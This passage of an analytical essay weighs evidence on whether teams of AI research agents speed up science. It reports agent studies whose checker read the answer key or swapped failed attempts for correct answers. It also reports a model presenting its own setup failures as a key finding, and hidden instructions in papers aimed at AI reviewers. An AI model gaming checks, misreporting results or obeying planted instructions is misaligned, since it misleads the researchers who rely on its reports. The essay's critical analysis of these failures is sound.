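| Minor | 120 | 24 | 20% |

Half of the criticisms that the referees rated major overturned the conclusion, compared with a fifth of those they rated minor. The referees therefore had some sense of which problems were serious, but an editor who had only the written reviews couldn't have known which criticisms overturned the conclusion.

Several of the 101 successful criticisms may concern the same paper, so the number of wrong papers may be lower. A script can also contain mistakes or test a slightly different question from the one the referee raised. Still, another agent can read and rerun a script, which gives referees a way to settle disagreements that written arguments alone don't provide.

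Sending a paper to more text-only referees would probably help less than running the tests. All 21 text-only judging setups in the study failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled. Many of the agents also ran on the same families of models and shared blind spots. Torres cites a similar case from a protein-design competition, where Yue Shen's team assigned one agent to review the others' work. The reviewer helped, but it sometimes shared the other agents' mistaken assumptions.

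Written review is also easy to manipulate. The researcher Nick Brown found hidden text in the figures of published papers that instructed AI reviewers to assess the papers positively. Such instructions can't change what a script calculates from the data, but code and data files could also contain hidden instructions for the agent that reads them.

### How leaked answers came to light

The journal's most revealing episode happened because its referees stopped work. The account that paid for the models ran out of credit, and while the panel waited, the agent editor read the code of three submissions in the queue. Within 15 minutes it had found a gap between code and claim in each:

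- In one study, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- In another, the instructions gave a model the very functions that it was supposed to discover.
- In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Within a hundred seconds of the editor posting a warning, another agent had checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrawn the paper. Without the leak, the method's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

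A referee who read only the manuscript would have had little chance of finding this leak, because the manuscript could describe a sensible method and accurately report the score. Checking the score against the output files wouldn't have helped either, since they would also have contained 91.7%. The reviewer had to look at how the program got its answers. In these cases reading the code was enough to find the leak, and running it without the leaked answers showed how much of the result was left.

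The quick withdrawal also shows an advantage of a shared chat room. An agent that had nothing to do with the three submissions could act on the warning at once, whereas a human journal might take months to tell other authors about a common error. But the agents had produced four flawed studies before anyone looked at the code, so the episode is as much evidence of unreliable research as of useful reviewing.

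### From numbers to conclusions

The corrected result also illustrates the agents' most common error of interpretation. The two percentages are consistent with 44 and then 31 correct answers out of 48 questions. If the method chose between two options each time, guessing would give a result at least as far from half as 31 out of 48 about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

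A method that is right 65% of the time could easily produce this result, so the result doesn't show that the method fails. The test's 48 questions are too few to distinguish such a method from guessing. With 200 questions, an accuracy of 64.6% would be very unlikely to come from luck. A researcher can claim there is no effect only if the experiment is large enough to rule out any effect that would matter.

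Agents treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed in 68% of their 552 abstracts that reported a null result. Human researchers often make the same mistake, and without a count from comparable human abstracts, it is unclear whether agents make it more often. The mistake is especially damaging in a community where most studies fail to support their hypothesis, because other agents may read the abstract and abandon an idea that nobody has properly tested.

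The agents' journal also flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. Agents sometimes mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. The errors were real entries in the output files, so a reviewer that checked the graph against the files without reading the error messages would have approved it and missed that the model had never received the questions.

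Kosmos's evaluators found the same pattern, with interpretations the least accurate type of statement. In mathematics, a proof checker can do part of the review, but no program can decide whether a null result supports the sentence written about it. The server could still automate some of the work, for example by rejecting any abstract that claims "no effect" unless the study states the smallest effect it could have detected.

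### More rigorous than human work?

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' studies with 202 human preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models rated the full texts, with the authors' names removed, on a 10-point scale. The table gives the difference between the average scores that Maier reports.

| Criterion | Agents' score minus human score |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
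| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that AI agents produced more rigorous research than humans, but the comparison supports this only for the first of 35 laboratories, where the agents followed a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 scored slightly below the human preprints, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The procedure therefore seems to explain the high scores better than the use of agents does, and human researchers might benefit from it too.

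The judges were also text-only AI models, a kind of reviewer that did badly elsewhere in the same study. They could reward a paper for stating its limits clearly and describing its code in detail, but they couldn't check whether the code did what the paper claimed. This may partly explain why the agents' papers outscored human preprints on whether their claims matched the evidence, even though the agents' own journal flagged three-quarters of its submissions for exaggeration. The human preprints may also have contained more exaggeration, or the journal's submissions may have been worse than the studies in the comparison.

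High scores from AI judges are becoming common. Torres (2026), in *No. 027*, describes ScientistTwo, a team of agents from Google whose papers scored higher than human papers accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. The reviewers were again AI. A better test of rigour would be to give a sample of agent and human papers to reviewers who could run the code, then count how many of the main conclusions they confirmed.

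### Fewer new ideas

The blinded comparison shows only a small human lead on novelty, but a second comparison showed a much larger one. It covered the agents' most popular subject, continual learning, which is the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it lose what it learned before. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues compared the agents' 125 core studies with 166 human papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026.

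| | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 11% | 76% |

In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a small test system they had built themselves and went no further. When agents and humans studied the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others in the field could use.

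The comparison is unfair to the agents because the human papers had passed a selection that favours new methods and the agents' studies had not. If the conferences accept a quarter of submissions and 90% of the accepted papers introduce something new, the share among all submissions could be as low as 22.5%, close to the agents' 20%. But selection would explain the whole gap only if almost every rejected paper contained nothing new, which is unlikely when authors know what the conferences favour. A fairer test would use human preprints on the same subject, including rejected ones.

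The agents also worked under different conditions. They had twelve weeks, small models and topics chosen by other people, and they earned as much credit for a careful negative result as for a new method. Those conditions should lead to more diagnosis and less invention, but the gap is wide enough that the agents probably do find it harder to turn a finding into something new. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation with working scientists, reaches a similar conclusion.

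The agents built on one another's work less than the number of studies might suggest. If one study cites a second, which cites a third, the three form a chain, and long chains can indicate that knowledge is accumulating. Random citation would have produced chains at least as long as the agents' chains. A shared server evidently made earlier studies easy to find without leading the agents to extend them step by step.

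Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues also ran controlled trials in which some agents could see one another's scores. Those agents converged on an approach that scored well early instead of exploring others. This fits Zollman's simulations, where researchers who see everyone's results can settle too soon, but it seems to conflict with the small test in which agents did worse without their forum. The results may differ because agents can use a forum to share explanations and failed attempts, which help those trying other approaches, while scores show only which approach is ahead.

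## Whether faster steps make faster science

The 936 agents worked mostly with small language models, so they rarely had to wait for anything except a computer. In a laboratory science, waiting can take up most of a project. Suppose a project lasts 26 weeks, with 18 weeks of laboratory work and 8 of reading, planning and analysis. If a team of agents cuts those 8 weeks to 1, the project takes 19 weeks, a speed-up of 1.4. Even if the agents needed no time, the project would take 18 weeks and the speed-up would still round to 1.4. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit.

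Zhang quotes Tiago Costa, one of the Imperial College scientists who tried Co-Scientist, comparing discovery to a 100-metre race that a scientist with an AI assistant might start from the 30-metre mark. Running 70 metres instead of 100 is also a speed-up of about 1.4. Costa was speaking figuratively, but his comparison implies a far smaller speed-up than the one in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which compares Co-Scientist's two days with "most of a decade" of work by the Imperial group.

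Scientists can finish each project sooner without finishing more projects per year. Suppose the laboratory can handle one project at a time, and the scientists already analyse one project's data while the next is in the laboratory. With agents, each result then arrives seven weeks sooner, but the laboratory still completes one project every 18 weeks.

Seven weeks also matter little to a drug that will spend years in clinical trials. By April 2026 only a few drugs that AI had discovered or designed had reached such trials, and none had passed phase 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Shortening the trials would save much more time. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026) mentions an estimate that AI tools could cut the clinical phase by over 20%, or 17 months out of seven years. That is a forecast, though, and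 the article describes OpenAI's report as a policy pitch.

### Research without a laboratory

If all 26 weeks were reading, planning and analysis, the same eightfold cut would leave just over three weeks. If 4 of the weeks were long calculations that agents couldn't shorten, the project would take 6.75 weeks, a 3.9-fold speed-up. The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem comes close to the ideal case, because a program could check every proof.

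Most computational research has no such checker, and the gains seem to be smaller. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa used several economic models to estimate the effect on a researcher's whole output. In all of them, output more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

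METR had much better access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but outsiders can't fully check its reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

People also have to do whatever the agents can't. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which agents completed 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents a whole project, which was to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the agents hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

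### Where the human figures come from

The best-known claims about teams of AI research agents compare the agents' time with people's time, but the two times aren't equally well established.

| System | Agents' time | Human time | Basis of the human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, gene transfer | 2 days | Most of a decade | Remembered, and includes the experiments |
| Robin, reading 551 papers | 30 minutes | 540 hours | Assumed |
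| Robin, intellectual work in one cycle | Under 2 hours | 872–937 hours | Assumed |
| Virtual Lab, designing and building the pipeline | A few days | No figure | Impression |
| Mouse-brain team | 32 minutes | Months to a year | Assumed |
| Kosmos, one run | Up to 12 hours | 6.14 months | Judged by seven groups after reading the results |
| Kosmos, one run | Up to 12 hours | 4.1 months | Assumed |
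| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Years | Forecast |

None of the human times comes from timing people as they did the same job. For the Virtual Lab, Biohub quotes a scientist's opinion that the agents were "very fast". The Imperial group's remembered time at least comes from a real project, while the assumed times are only as reliable as their assumptions.

Self-reports are also doubtful. In a METR survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of between 1.4 and 2, but METR gives reasons to be sceptical of the size of this change.

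The speedup also depends on which steps the comparison includes. According to 凤凰网, PerturbAI took several months to generate the mouse-brain atlas. Suppose it took four months, and a person would have needed another six to interpret the atlas. At 174 working hours a month, the agents would have made interpretation almost 2,000 times faster, but data collection and interpretation together only 2.5 times faster. Neither figure includes the time needed to test a lead.

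### Trials with and without AI

A search found no controlled trials that timed research groups with and without a team of agents, though some may exist. The closest studies are of people working with AI on software.

METR (2026) asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A later trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both results were compatible with no effect.

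METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Developers who used agents also found it hard to report their time, because they often did unrelated work while they waited. A scientist supervising a team of agents would have the same difficulty.

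METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one computing task, and because it had no group without AI, it can't show how much time either model saved.

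### What becomes scarce

When ideas and analyses are quick to produce, the laboratory is the most obvious bottleneck. Google DeepMind writes that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities, and that for much of science "the lab sets the pace". If a laboratory could test ten leads from the mouse-brain project every six weeks, it would need more than 22 years to test one lead for each of the 1,947 genes.

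Someone therefore has to choose which findings to follow up, and experts' time is also scarce. The agents finished in 32 minutes, but if a specialist spent 20 minutes on the report for each gene, reading them all would take about 650 hours, or 16 weeks of full-time work. The cell biologist Sarah Teichmann told EconoTimes that AI tools could help researchers make that choice. That would shorten the list, but a specialist would still need to judge whether the agents had chosen well.

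Checking an agent's work can require the specialist who would otherwise have done it. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, warns in *Conjecture Machines* that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output. Zhang describes a case in which a Stanford geneticist gave Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region, and it found a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells only after she corrected the error.

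Biology has no equivalent of Lean to catch such mistakes. Joy Jiao, who leads life-sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a "hard-hard problem", because a solution is hard both to produce and to verify. Even in mathematics, people have to understand what the agents prove. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than mathematicians can review them.

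Automated laboratories could relieve part of the shortage. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million into a national network of them, and Google DeepMind has set up its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London. But the company acknowledges that automation is expensive and suits only some fields, and that robots can't make cells grow faster.

### Saving laboratory time by choosing better

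Developers of these systems argue that agents can also reduce the number of experiments needed. OpenAI's account of the mouse-brain project has a section called "Finding the next experiment worth doing". If agents can reliably identify such experiments, they save laboratory time as well as reading time.

Suppose the 18 weeks of laboratory work consist of six-week rounds, each with a one-in-three chance of success, so that a project needs three rounds on average. The table shows what happens if the agents' choices change that chance and all the other work takes one week.

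| Chance of success per round | Average rounds | Whole project | Speed-up over 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 13 weeks | 2.0 |
| 1 in 3 | 3 | 19 weeks | 1.4 |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 25 weeks | 1.04 |

Raising a suggestion's chance of success to one in two saves six weeks in the laboratory, nearly as much as the seven weeks saved at the desk. If the agents' suggestions are slightly worse than the scientists' own, almost the whole gain disappears. The suggestions' success rate therefore matters as much as how quickly the agents produce them.

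Google DeepMind's main example is the liver study, where Co-Scientist's targets did better than the scientist's, but five targets are far too few to estimate a success rate. A laboratory could measure success rates fairly easily by mixing suggestions from agents and scientists, testing them without knowing who made them, and counting the successes from each group.

### The argument for keeping humans in charge

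*Nature* accompanied the Co-Scientist and Robin papers with a news report, *Teams of AI agents boost speed of research*, and an editorial, *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*. The two titles are compatible, since agents can speed up many steps while people remain responsible for the quality of the research as a whole. According to Nature Asia, both development teams emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop.

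Schaffner and Torgler argue in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* that papers, code and critiques are becoming abundant, so the scarce skills are choosing questions, recognising failure and making decisions others can audit. *In defense of human led science* (Information Matters, 2026) supports using AI as an instrument under a scientist's control but opposes using it to replace the scientist.

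Human oversight requires more than a scientist's presence, however. The opinion article *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* asks how people can stay meaningfully engaged with systems they can't easily understand. A scientist who approved all 1,947 mouse-brain reports without reading them would add no judgement.

Only evidence can settle whether people will remain better than AI at choosing questions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" has overtaken that of human experts. If that holds up, the argument from human skill will weaken, but science will still need somebody to answer for the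 decisions.

### Writing code and releasing software

In software development, researchers have measured fast steps alongside slower final output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub for *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows activity after developers had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own.

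| Measure | Activity (before adoption = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months.

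Their explanation is that people still do much of the reviewing and releasing, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25. For a single stage that gives equal weight to the code it receives, $X$, and human effort, $H$, their type of model gives an output of

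$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where the exponent $-3$ is $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$. If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, so does $Y$. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 1.26. Unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

The mechanism probably carries over to research teams, because laboratory work and expert review come after the steps that agents speed up most. The figures may not carry over, and Demirer and colleagues warn against applying them to other fields. The loss could be greater in biology, because cell cultures can't be rushed the way code review can. It could be smaller if agents choose experiments well. The study also follows developers who use AI tools, not coordinated teams of agents, so it can't show the benefits or drawbacks of coordination.

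Discoveries may also get harder to make as the easier ones run out. EconoTimes cites a 2020 study by economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that keeping chip density growing at its early-1970s rate came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had then. Some of the extra work done by agents may likewise only maintain the present rate of progress.

### Research tasks at Epoch AI

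Fast work also saves less time if somebody has to redo it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. No model met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

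*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in its pilot experiment too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which could mislead a reader. The two best models Epoch tested met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would still have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision. A person therefore had to find and fix the mistakes, which uses up part of the time saved. Epoch now uses AI for basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time.

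Hong tested individual models, but a team could correct some of these weaknesses. Relying on first attempts is probably the easiest to fix, since a lead agent can ask for several attempts and compare them. Failing to pick out the key finding is harder to fix if every agent has the same idea of what matters. A model's preference for its own work is a particular problem for teams, because a verifier running on the same model might keep the worse version.

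### A trial that would settle the matter

A useful trial would randomly assign research groups to work with their usual tools, with one agent or with a team of agents. The single agent and the team would have the same budget, and all the groups would get the same laboratory time. Since nobody would have to give up AI altogether, fewer groups should refuse to take part than in METR's trial. Each group would register its project before learning its assignment, so that it couldn't hold back the projects best suited to agents.

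The researchers would measure the time from the question to a finding that an independent laboratory had reproduced. They would include failed projects, counting them as unfinished at the deadline, and would record human working hours, tokens and experiments separately. If the groups using teams of agents finished their reading sooner but confirmed their findings no earlier, the faster steps wouldn't have sped up the project. If those groups needed fewer experiments for each confirmed finding, the developers would be right about laboratory time. If groups using one agent did equally well, the gain wouldn't come from dividing the work.

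Such a trial would be expensive. If two-thirds of projects take between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median time, the trial would need about 35 groups using teams of agents and 35 using their usual tools to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold speed-up. Adding 35 groups that use a single agent would bring the total to 105. At 26 weeks per group, that is more than 50 years of work.

Tests on short tasks cost far less. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that timing people on 50 one-hour tasks with a new model would cost around $10,000, and perhaps ten times that for experts in a valuable field. The proposal only estimates how long people would take without AI, so it would need a real comparison group. A sensible first step might be to give every group the same question and dataset, let each choose ten experiments and have one laboratory run them all. This would measure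 how long the groups took to choose and how often their choices succeeded, but not what they would learn from doing the experiments themselves.

Even the full trial could overstate the benefit to science as a whole. If groups with agents sent more samples to a shared facility, other scientists would wait longer for their results. The trial would also measure that lost time if it assigned whole facilities, instead of individual groups, to each arrangement.
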